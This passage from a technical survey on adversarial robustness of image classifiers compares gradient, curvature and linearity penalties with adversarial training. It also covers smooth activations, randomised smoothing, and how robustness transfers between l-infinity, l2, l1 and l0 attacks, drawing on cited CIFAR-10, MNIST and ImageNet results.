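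Keeping the Jacobian small may not be enough to make a classifier robust, because the relative sizes of its singular values also matter. The three-pixel classifier's Jacobian has singular values of 4.58 and 2 and a Frobenius norm of 5. If both singular values were 3.54, the Frobenius norm would be the same, but the largest effect of an l2 attack on the scores would fall by 23%. But Noack and colleagues don't recommend making all the singular values equal, because a classifier has to respond more strongly to some features than to others.

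They don't present the method as a practical defence, since it needs a network that is already robust. Some of its benefit across norms may come from that network, although they argue that the extra gain from smoother maps suggests that the method does more than copy it.

### Which pairs remain untested

The table shows where these studies compared one penalty with another. "None" means they made no such comparison for that pair of penalty and attack.

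| Penalty (matched attack) | l-infinity attack | l2 attack | l1 attack | l0 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, l1 (l-infinity) | Tied with l2 (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues) | Only through one-step training, with little effect (Mehouachi and Jabari) | None | None |
| Gradient, l2 (l2) | Tied with l1; behind Frobenius (Jakubovitz and Giryes) | Behind Frobenius | None | Ahead of Frobenius on MNIST, behind on CIFAR-10 |
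| Gradient, l-infinity (l1) | None | None | None | None |
| Jacobian, Frobenius (l2) | Behind two-to-infinity (Tsyganov and colleagues) | Best of three l2 penalties | None | Mixed |
| Jacobian, spectral (l2) | Close to Frobenius | None | None | None |
| Jacobian, two-to-infinity (l1) | Best of four | None | None | None |

The l1 column is empty, and no study tried the l-infinity gradient penalty, perhaps because it acts on only one gradient entry at a time. Finlay and Oberman mostly tested matched pairs, so their results don't fill these gaps. The gaps are serious because l1 attacks depend on the largest gradient entry, and we can infer little about that entry from the agreement between the l1 and l2 norms.

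No standard norm exactly matches l0 attacks, but a penalty can still be derived from the first-order estimate. Each pixel's total would be the sum of the absolute gradient entries for its three colour values, and the penalty could be the sum of the $k$ largest totals, where $k$ is the number of pixels the attacker may change. This penalty might not help much, because the estimate is unreliable for changes as large as those in an l0 attack.

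## How close do penalties come to adversarial training?

A gradient penalty acts on the loss at the original image, but an attacker can move some distance away, where the gradient may be quite different. Models trained with penalties have usually been less robust than adversarially trained ones. In a 2024 comparison on ImageNet, the penalty gave 4.5 points lower robust accuracy and took 63% as long to train. In a 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10, the gap was almost 13 points, and the penalty took 43% as long.

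### What a small gradient leaves out

A gradient penalty can miss a sharp rise in the loss near the image, as an example with a single ReLU unit shows. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value through $100\max(0,\,x-0.51)$, and the image has $x=0.5$. The gradient there is 0, so the penalty has nothing to reduce. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 can raise the value to 0.531, which adds about 2.1 to the loss.

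This is why Finlay and Oberman's robustness condition, introduced earlier, requires a small linear approximation error $\omega(\epsilon)$ as well as a large margin and a small gradient. Ordinary training enlarges the margin and the penalty shrinks the gradient, but neither directly controls $\omega$.

The three-pixel classifier is linear, so $\omega$ is 0 and the guaranteed l-infinity distance is the margin divided by the l1 norm of its gradient, $0.5/9 \approx 0.056$. If a penalty cut the norm to 1 without changing the margin, the distance would rise to 0.5. But suppose the classifier were also curved, and the margin could fall 0.45 below its linear estimate within a distance of 0.1. Subtracting 0.45 from the margin leaves 0.05, and the linear estimate itself can fall by 0.1 over that distance, so robustness would not be guaranteed even at 0.1.

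Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a deep network, because it is a maximum over all images and perturbations. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and fitting an extreme-value distribution, but the estimates were sometimes too low. For one penalised CIFAR-10 network, the estimate gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error at 8/255, but attacks reached 58.7%. A simpler bound avoids $\omega$ by using the largest gradient norm anywhere, but this bound on the error was 100% at every l-infinity budget.

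Roth and colleagues also have evidence for their argument, described earlier, that a gradient penalty generally misses the direction that changes the scores most. They found that the perturbations of iterative l2 attacks line up with that direction, the Jacobian's dominant singular vector. They conclude that neither gradient penalties nor one-step adversarial training can in general protect a network against iterative attacks. This is a good reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't predict its size.

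### How far the linear estimate reaches

The linear estimate fails sooner than one might expect. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an image can change before the Jacobian stops predicting a network's response. The paper tests image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, so its figures describe the features and not the loss. It measures the change in grey levels, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value.

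The estimate counted as failing once the squared length of the response was off by more than about 10%, or its average cosine with the prediction fell below 0.9. Across seven ordinarily trained encoders, the estimate failed for the median image at 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels in random directions, and sooner in the most sensitive direction. An l-infinity attack that uses its full budget of 4/255 on every value moves the image by four grey levels, at least 12 times as far.

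The Jacobian can underestimate or overestimate how far the features move. In random directions, they at first moved further than estimated. In the most sensitive direction, they moved much less, at most about 18% of the estimated distance for a perturbation of roughly one grey level.

Adversarial training did not extend this range. In ResNet-50 networks trained against l2 attacks with budgets from 0.03 to 5, the median stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, while the mean square of the predicted response fell by a factor of about 1,700.

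This counts less against penalties than it may seem to, because the 10% tolerance is relative. When the predicted change is tiny, even a large relative error may leave the actual change smaller than the margin an attacker has to overcome. The result does mean that a network can become robust without the linear estimate being accurate across the whole budget.

### The 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman compared their squared l1 penalty with seven-step adversarial training on ReLU networks of the same design. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two attacks less affected by misleading local gradients, and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

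| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.1 |
| l1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.2 |
| l1 penalty, weight 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points, which is roughly the gap at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and the network trained at 2/255. But the gap between that penalty and the network trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points.

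The penalised network has a lower clean error than its adversarially trained rival, 9.02% against 16.33%, but the network trained at 2/255 does better than the penalised one on clean images and at both budgets. On these figures, the penalty's only advantage over training at 2/255 is that it saves time. However, the experiments covered only two penalty weights, and a heavier l1 penalty might have closed some of the gap at 8/255.

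The l2 results look better for penalties. With a weight of 1, the l2 penalty raised the average length of the smallest successful perturbation to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. However, that network was trained on l-infinity attacks, so the comparison favours the penalty, which used the same norm as the test. The penalised network also had a higher clean error, at 20.31%. With a weight of 0.1, the penalised network had an average perturbation length of 0.63 and a clean error of 8.03%. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 did better on both measures, with 0.66 and 6.17%, even though it was also trained on l-infinity attacks.

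On ImageNet, the l2 penalty raised the average distance from 0.55 to 1.75, while the clean top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring) rose from 6.94% to 10.26%. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet model to compare against, because training one would have taken too long.

### A closer result on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to adversarial training, and on a harder dataset. They used a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, and trained it for 100 epochs from pretrained weights. Their penalty is the unsquared l1 norm of the input gradient, the norm matched to l-infinity attacks. With pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, the training loss is

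$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \epsilon = 4/255 .$$

This is proportional to $L + 1.5\,\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so the penalty has the weight that first-order theory gives to a budget of 6/255.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| l1 penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
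| Three-step PGD training at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The robust accuracies were measured under AutoAttack, a much harder test than the one used on CIFAR-10. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the weight on the ordinary loss to 0.6 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48%, but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Training with the penalty took 63% as long as three-step adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for the penalty and eight for three-step training. Two-step training would need six, so it would be a fairer comparison in terms of compute.

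The gap widens as the budget grows, from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. One would expect this from a first-order method, because doubling the budget doubles the linear part of the rise in loss but roughly quadruples the part due to curvature, and the penalty directly controls only the linear part. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might have been larger if the adversarially trained model had been trained at those budgets. They also tested budgets of up to 32/255 with 100-step PGD, and the gap stayed below 10 points.

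One-step adversarial training, which to first order is the same as a gradient penalty, can fail far more abruptly. Mehouachi and Jabari trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and tested them with AutoAttack at the training budget. Robust accuracy was 74.72% at 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255, but 0.00% at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 was still 84.89%, so the clean results would not have revealed the collapse.

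The adversarially trained Swin Transformer has large gradients on clean images that it misclassifies, while the penalised one has small gradients on many of the clean images it misclassifies. The penalty therefore partly shrinks gradients on images that an attacker doesn't need to change. This might account for part of the gap, though nobody has tested it.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling where the gradient is large instead of how large it is. In both robust networks, the gradient was strongest along the edges in the image, while in the ordinary network it was strongest in flat areas. They trained another network to align the gradient of a class score with the image's edges. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 76.80% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was well below that of the network trained with the norm penalty, but well above the ordinary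 network's, which was zero.

### Why smooth activations matter

The activation function made a far larger difference than any choice of penalty norm in the experiments described so far. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of a similar shape. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty or with three-step PGD.

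| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust at 4/255 | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points for networks trained with the penalty and by 1 point for adversarially trained networks. With smooth activations, the penalised networks were within 3 points of the adversarially trained ones in robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

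One unit shows why. Suppose it adds $a\,\sigma(wx+b)$ to the loss, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Its contribution to the input gradient is $a\,w\,\sigma'(wx+b)$, and to find out how the bias $b$ affects that contribution, training needs the derivative

$$a\,w\,\sigma''(wx+b).$$

For ReLU, $\sigma'$ is either 0 or 1, and $\sigma''$ is 0 everywhere except at the kink. The derivative therefore doesn't show the effect of changing $b$, even though a small change might switch the unit on or off and add or remove its whole contribution. An update that looks helpful can flip many units and make the gradient larger. With GeLU or SiLU, $\sigma'$ changes gradually, so the derivative reflects the effect of $b$. Smoothness also helps after training, because the gradient can't jump as the image changes.

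Gradient penalties can still help ReLU networks, since Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU and gained a good deal. Their finite-difference method may have helped, because it compares the loss at two nearby points, so a unit that switches on or off between them affects the update. The ReLU result for ResNet-50 also comes from a single penalty weight, which was evidently too large for that network. A smaller one would probably have preserved more clean accuracy.

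Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed unless they were trained with both an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes sharply early in training. The same problem may have caused some of the earlier failures of gradient penalties.

Smoother is not always better, at least for adversarial training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used families of activation functions with adjustable curvature, such as

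$$\frac1\alpha\ln\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows and has a maximum second derivative of $\alpha/4$. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three methods of adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. They ran each setting only once, but the pattern was the same across methods and datasets.

The maximum is about 0.8 for GeLU and 0.5 for SiLU, both far below that range. A somewhat sharper activation might therefore also suit gradient penalties, but Yu and colleagues tested only adversarial training, which depends much less on smoothness.

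Curvature and smoothness are also separate properties. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low-curvature activations reduce robust overfitting, a drop in robust accuracy on test images late in training, even when the activations are not smooth.

### Penalising curvature

If the trouble is that the gradient changes near the image, one reply is to penalise the change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss around an image by a quadratic. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the decision, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. For positive $\nu$, they proved that the shortest successful l2 perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

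$$\|r^*\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c=1$ and a gradient of length 1, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature $\nu$ vanishes, and falls to 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and 0.2 at $\nu=40$. At $\nu=40$, shrinking the gradient to zero raises the bound only to 0.22, so a gradient penalty alone would achieve almost nothing.

Adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool images and found that the Hessian's eigenvalues shrank sharply. Before fine-tuning, the network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gap narrowed because a one-step attack is nearly as effective as a 20-step attack when the loss is closer to linear.

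To test whether low curvature causes the robustness, they built a penalty called CURE, which compares gradients at two points:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The direction $z$ follows the sign of the gradient, along which the curvature tends to be high. The step $h$ has to be finite because the Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere, and the scores change slope only at the kinks.

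Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 36.3% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with CURE and 43.7% for one trained adversarially. On a Wide ResNet, the accuracies were 41.4% and 45.8%. They describe CURE as on par with adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. But an ordinary network scored 0.0% in the same test, so reducing curvature achieves most of the gain from adversarial training.

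### Penalising departures from the linear estimate

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the error of the linear approximation itself. Their measure is the largest error anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\right| .$$

By the triangle inequality, a perturbation within the budget changes the loss by at most $|\delta^\top\nabla_x L|+\gamma$. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) therefore penalises both terms, using the perturbation at which the linear estimate has the largest error. Qin and colleagues found that penalising $\gamma$ alone can be enough, but that penalising the gradient term as well worked better on ImageNet.

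Finding that perturbation takes an inner search, as in adversarial training, but with far fewer steps. LLR thus addresses the objection about what happens away from the image, but gives up part of the saving in computation. Adversarial training can't be shortened in the same way. In CIFAR-10 networks that Qin and colleagues trained with one or two PGD steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 for four or more steps.

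They compared several methods on a Wide ResNet with softplus, another smooth activation. They tested on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks at 8/255, the strongest of which targeted every wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
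| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Whether LLR or adversarial training does better depends on the attack. Adversarial training leads LLR by 2.5 points under the weak attack but trails it by 2.3 under the strongest. Older comparisons that tested penalties and adversarial training only against PGD may therefore be misleading, though the error could favor either method. The CURE network remains 3.4 points behind adversarial training even under the strongest attack.

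On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% robust accuracy at 4/255 on the first 1,000 test images, the best published result at the time, and trained five times faster than adversarial training. The penalised Swin Transformer has since passed it, but with a newer architecture, so the two figures don't show which penalty is better.

Later researchers have mostly used linearity penalties to stabilise one-step adversarial training instead of replacing it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty based on the same error to prevent catastrophic overfitting. ELLE, a 2024 penalty by Rocamora and colleagues, avoids input gradients in the penalty term altogether. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE draws two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the l-infinity budget, picks a random point $x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b$ between them, and penalises

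$$\left|L(x_c)-(1-\alpha)L(x_a)-\alpha L(x_b)\right|^2 .$$

If the losses at the two ends are 1.00 and 1.10, a linear loss would be 1.05 halfway between. If the actual loss there is 1.07, the penalty is the squared difference, 0.0004, or 0.4 after multiplying by the usual CIFAR-10 weight of 1,000. Computing the penalty takes three forward passes. The penalty measures linearity only between random points, so training still relies on the one-step attack to find the harmful directions.

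### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, removed input derivatives from training completely. Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU layer changes its input $z$ in a single direction:

$$\max(0,z) = (I-vv^\top)z, \qquad v = \frac{z-|z|}{\|z-|z|\|_2},$$

where the maximum and the absolute value apply to each entry separately. For $z=(3,-4,-3)$, the vector $v$ is $(0,-0.8,-0.6)$, and removing that component leaves $(3,0,0)$. The layer has added a correction of $(0,4,3)$.

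The training procedure uses these corrections as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record each layer's correction.
2. Send each correction through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed, which gives a change in the class scores.
3. Multiply that change by a random number between −1 and 1 and add it to the network's actual scores.
4. Penalise the network if the altered scores no longer support its original prediction.

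The corrections show where the network amplifies its input, but they don't depend on the correct label, so they don't necessarily point towards the nearest decision boundary.

Johnson and Rim tested the method on MNIST with AutoAttack. They state l2 budgets as a fraction of the image's l2 length. That length is about 9.2, so a budget of 0.150 corresponds to about 1.4.

| Relative l2 budget | No defence | Penalty | Three-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
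|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim regard the parity between the penalty and adversarial training at small budgets as their main result. This parity is weak evidence that the two are equally effective, because the undefended network does nearly as well at those budgets. At 0.010, the four networks' scores differ by at most ten test images. The results at 0.075 and 0.150 are more informative. The penalty clearly makes the network more robust, but it trails even three-step adversarial training, by 1.2 points at 0.075 and 12.2 points at 0.150.

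An epoch took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and 110.5 with 40-step training. Johnson and Rim estimate that three-step training would take about 13.4 seconds, so the penalty is barely faster than a method that does better at the larger budgets. Under l-infinity attacks, the penalty gave lower accuracy than both kinds of PGD training at every budget tested. At 0.1, accuracy was 70.05% with the penalty, 86.47% with three-step training and 88.67% with 40-step training, even though all of the PGD training had used l2 attacks.

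## Does robustness in one norm carry over to others?

A network that withstands attacks in one norm also withstands small enough attacks in every other norm, but the attack sizes guaranteed by geometry are far below the customary budgets. In trained networks, robustness often carries over beyond this guarantee between l-infinity and l2, but usually not between l-infinity and l1. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that one CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks had 59.7% accuracy under l2 attacks and 6.3% under l1 attacks.

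### Guaranteed conversions

Robustness is certain to carry over from one norm ball to any other ball it contains. A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to an l2 length of $r$ also withstands every l-infinity perturbation up to $r/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, because these lie inside the l2 ball. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees only 2.3/255 in l-infinity, and guaranteeing 8/255 would require an l2 radius of 1.74. For a fixed l2 radius, the guaranteed l-infinity radius shrinks as images get larger. On ImageNet, $\sqrt d$ is 388, and an l2 radius of 3 guarantees about 2/255.

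The other conversions work the same way. Each row below starts from a commonly used CIFAR-10 budget and gives the largest budget it covers in each of the other norms.

| Guarantee | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | l0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| l1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 | 4 |

The l1 guarantee is the only one that covers any l0 attacks, because changing a pixel completely adds at most 3 to the perturbation's l1 norm. These figures assume the worst case, in which the classifier fails as soon as a perturbation leaves the guaranteed ball.

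### Randomised smoothing

Gaussian randomised smoothing is a common way of getting an l2 guarantee for a large network. The smoothed classifier adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the network picks that class with probability $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an l2 length below

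$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The guarantee is in l2 because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the perturbed image depends only on the perturbation's l2 length. Among all networks with the same $p$, the most fragile has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. For that network, the probability of the original class falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $\|\delta\|_2=r$.

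With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the l2 radius is 0.58, which exceeds the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10. The same guarantee covers an l-infinity radius of 2.7/255. Reaching 8/255 at the same $p$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Pixel values only range from 0 to 1, so few networks could recognise much with that amount of noise. On ImageNet, 4/255 would require a standard deviation of 2.6.

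Raising $p$ doesn't help much, because we can only estimate $p$ by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about $3.8\sigma$. A better proof can't improve the l-infinity figure either if it uses only $p$. The most fragile network with a given $p$ has a flat boundary, which could be at right angles to a perturbation that changes every value by $r/\sqrt d$. The guarantee would fail just beyond that size.

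### The MNIST network that seemed to resist l2 attacks

An early case suggested that far more robustness carries over than geometry guarantees. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3. Robustness to all such attacks would guarantee robustness to l2 attacks only up to a budget of 0.3. Yet when they attacked the network with l2 PGD, it kept good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, where some of the perturbed digits might confuse a person.

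Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked the same network with a wider range of methods in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). The table gives accuracy at an l2 budget of 1.5.

| l2 attack | Uses the network's gradients | l-infinity-trained | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Yes | 96% | 48% |
| DeepFool | Yes | 91% | 18% |
| PGD | Yes | 88% | 13% |
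| Pointwise | No | 71% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | No | 37% | 21% |
| Best of all l2 attacks for each image | – | 35% | 8% |

The Boundary Attack follows the decision boundary towards the original image, using only the predicted class. Against the l-infinity-trained network, it found adversarial examples at a median l2 distance of 1.4, whereas earlier PGD results had put the median above 5. The median for the ordinary network was 1.1, so l-infinity training had improved l2 robustness very little.

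Training against l-infinity perturbations made the network less robust to l0 perturbations. Schott and colleagues' Pointwise attack needed to change a median of 4 pixels to fool the l-infinity-trained network, compared with 9 for the ordinary one. When up to 12 pixels could change, the l-infinity-trained network had 0% accuracy and the ordinary network had 19%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained why the gradient attacks had failed. Nearly all the filters in the network's first layer have tiny weights. The three that matter each have one large weight, and apply a threshold to single pixels:

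$$\max(0,\ \alpha(x_i-0.3)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max(0,\ \alpha(x_i-0.7)).$$

Most MNIST pixels are black (0) or white (1). An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so these units almost never switch on or off. The loss is flat but smooth, and l-infinity PGD works properly.

An l2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, since moving eight pixels from 0 to 0.5 takes an l2 length of only 1.41. But at $x_i=0$ the unit is off and its derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate that changing the pixel would help the attack. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss and found that it rises in steps, with flat stretches between them. PGD has no gradient to follow on the flat stretches, while a gradient-free attack can find a step by chance.

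Accuracy under PGD alone can be misleading, as their own l-infinity-trained network shows. At an l2 budget of 2, it had 78.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 74.7% for a network trained against l2 attacks. Under all l2 attacks together, its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 71.8% for the l2-trained network. Oddly, this means the l2-trained network could have lowered its training loss by learning the thresholds, but training produced a solution with a higher loss and much greater robustness.

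Training one network against all three norms didn't fix the problem. Networks trained separately for each norm reached 91.1% accuracy against l-infinity attacks, 78.5% against l1 and 71.8% against l2. The best single network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three attacks classified only 52.4% of images correctly under every attack. It had learned thresholds to resist the l-infinity attacks, and these masked its gradients from the l1 and l2 attacks. Training with a strong gradient attack therefore doesn't protect against gradient masking.

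Rounding pixels to black or white is an unusually easy way to resist l-infinity perturbations on MNIST, because most of its pixels are already close to one or the other. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images rounded this way, and it kept 64% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.3 without adversarial training. Photographs have far more intermediate values, so a simple threshold would destroy much of the picture.

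### Transfer on photographs

Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to how robustness carries over between norms. They trained the same small residual network three times, each time against perturbations bounded in a different norm, at the usual budget for that norm.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
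| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

All three networks do reasonably well in l2. Croce and Hein attribute this to l2 perturbations falling between the other two kinds. The l-infinity and l1 attacks have the least in common, and robustness transfers poorly between them in both directions.

The dual norms are another reason to think that l-infinity robustness may not carry over to l1. An l1 attacker needs only a few large gradient entries, and Lunk and colleagues found that l-infinity training makes gradients sparser, which suggests that it may leave those large entries in place.

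On ImageNet, l2 training looks like a better compromise than l-infinity training, at least for one architecture. With l-infinity training, a ResNet-50 had 29.8% accuracy against l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255, 17.7% against l2 attacks of radius 2 and 0.0% against l1 attacks of radius 255. With l2 training, the accuracies were 25.0%, 40.5% and 14.0%, respectively, so accuracy fell by 4.8 points in l-infinity but rose much more in the other two norms. Architecture also matters. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, had 40.1% accuracy in l2 after l-infinity training, about the same as the l2-trained ResNet-50, but only 3.1% in l1.

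Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, had reached a similar view of l2 training with a wider set of attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against 32 attacks of five types:

| Attack | What it limits | Budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Largest change to any value | 1/255 to 32/255, six values |
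| l2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.59 to 18.8, six values |
| l1 | Total change | 37.5 to 2,400, seven values |
| JPEG | Largest change to any coefficient that JPEG compression uses to store the image | 0.03 to 1, six values |
| Elastic | Size of a smoothed field of shifts that moves the pixels around | 0.25 to 16, seven values |

One study compared l2 training at budgets from 1.18 to 18.8 with l-infinity training at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Training in l2 gave slightly lower accuracy against l-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against the other four types. Larger l2 budgets don't explain the higher accuracy. By the rule for comparable budgets, 1/255 in l-infinity corresponds to 1.52 in l2, so the l2 budgets were, if anything, a little small.

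Elastic training at budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size and lowered it against every other type. Kang and colleagues don't claim this list of attacks is complete, and some of the attacks were mild. Every attack was designed to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing just any error. Their l1 attack used an algorithm that Tramèr and Boneh found to be weak, so the l1 accuracies in particular are probably too high.

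The l1 weakness persists in more recent tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten networks from RobustBench, accuracy in the worst norm averaged 23.5 points below accuracy in l-infinity. The networks trained in l-infinity were consistently weakest in l1. Averaged over the norms, the drop was 12.3 points.

### A case where two norms must conflict

Is the poor transfer between l-infinity and l1 a failure of training, or is it unavoidable? Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data it is unavoidable. Their toy distribution has two equally likely labels, $y=-1$ and $y=1$, and $d+1$ features:

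$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0,\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The first feature alone is a strong clue to the class. Each of the others is almost pure noise, but together they are also a strong clue, because averaging them cancels the noise. In the theorem, the attacker can change the input by up to $2\eta$ in the l-infinity norm or by up to 2 in the l1 norm. For every classifier, the average of the error rates under these two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always guessing the same class.

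The proof is short:

1. With the l-infinity budget, the attacker shifts each weak feature by $-2y\eta$. The weak features now look exactly like those of the opposite class, and $x_0$ is unchanged.
2. With the l1 budget, the attacker spends everything on $x_0$ and reverses its sign. The weak features are unchanged.
3. An example of class 1 after the first attack has an $x_0$ typical of class 1 and weak features typical of class −1. An example of class −1 after the second attack has exactly the same distribution.
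4. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, so whatever it gains on one it loses on the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 1.

With $d=3{,}072$, $\alpha=3$ and $p_0=0.95$, the l-infinity budget is 0.108. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ has 95% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and 0% under the l1 attack. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 0.1% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and 99.8% under the l1 attack.

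The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, such as l1.5 and l3, but not to l2, which is its own dual. It also requires perturbation budgets large enough to completely reverse each kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real images are much more complicated, and that such results don't necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

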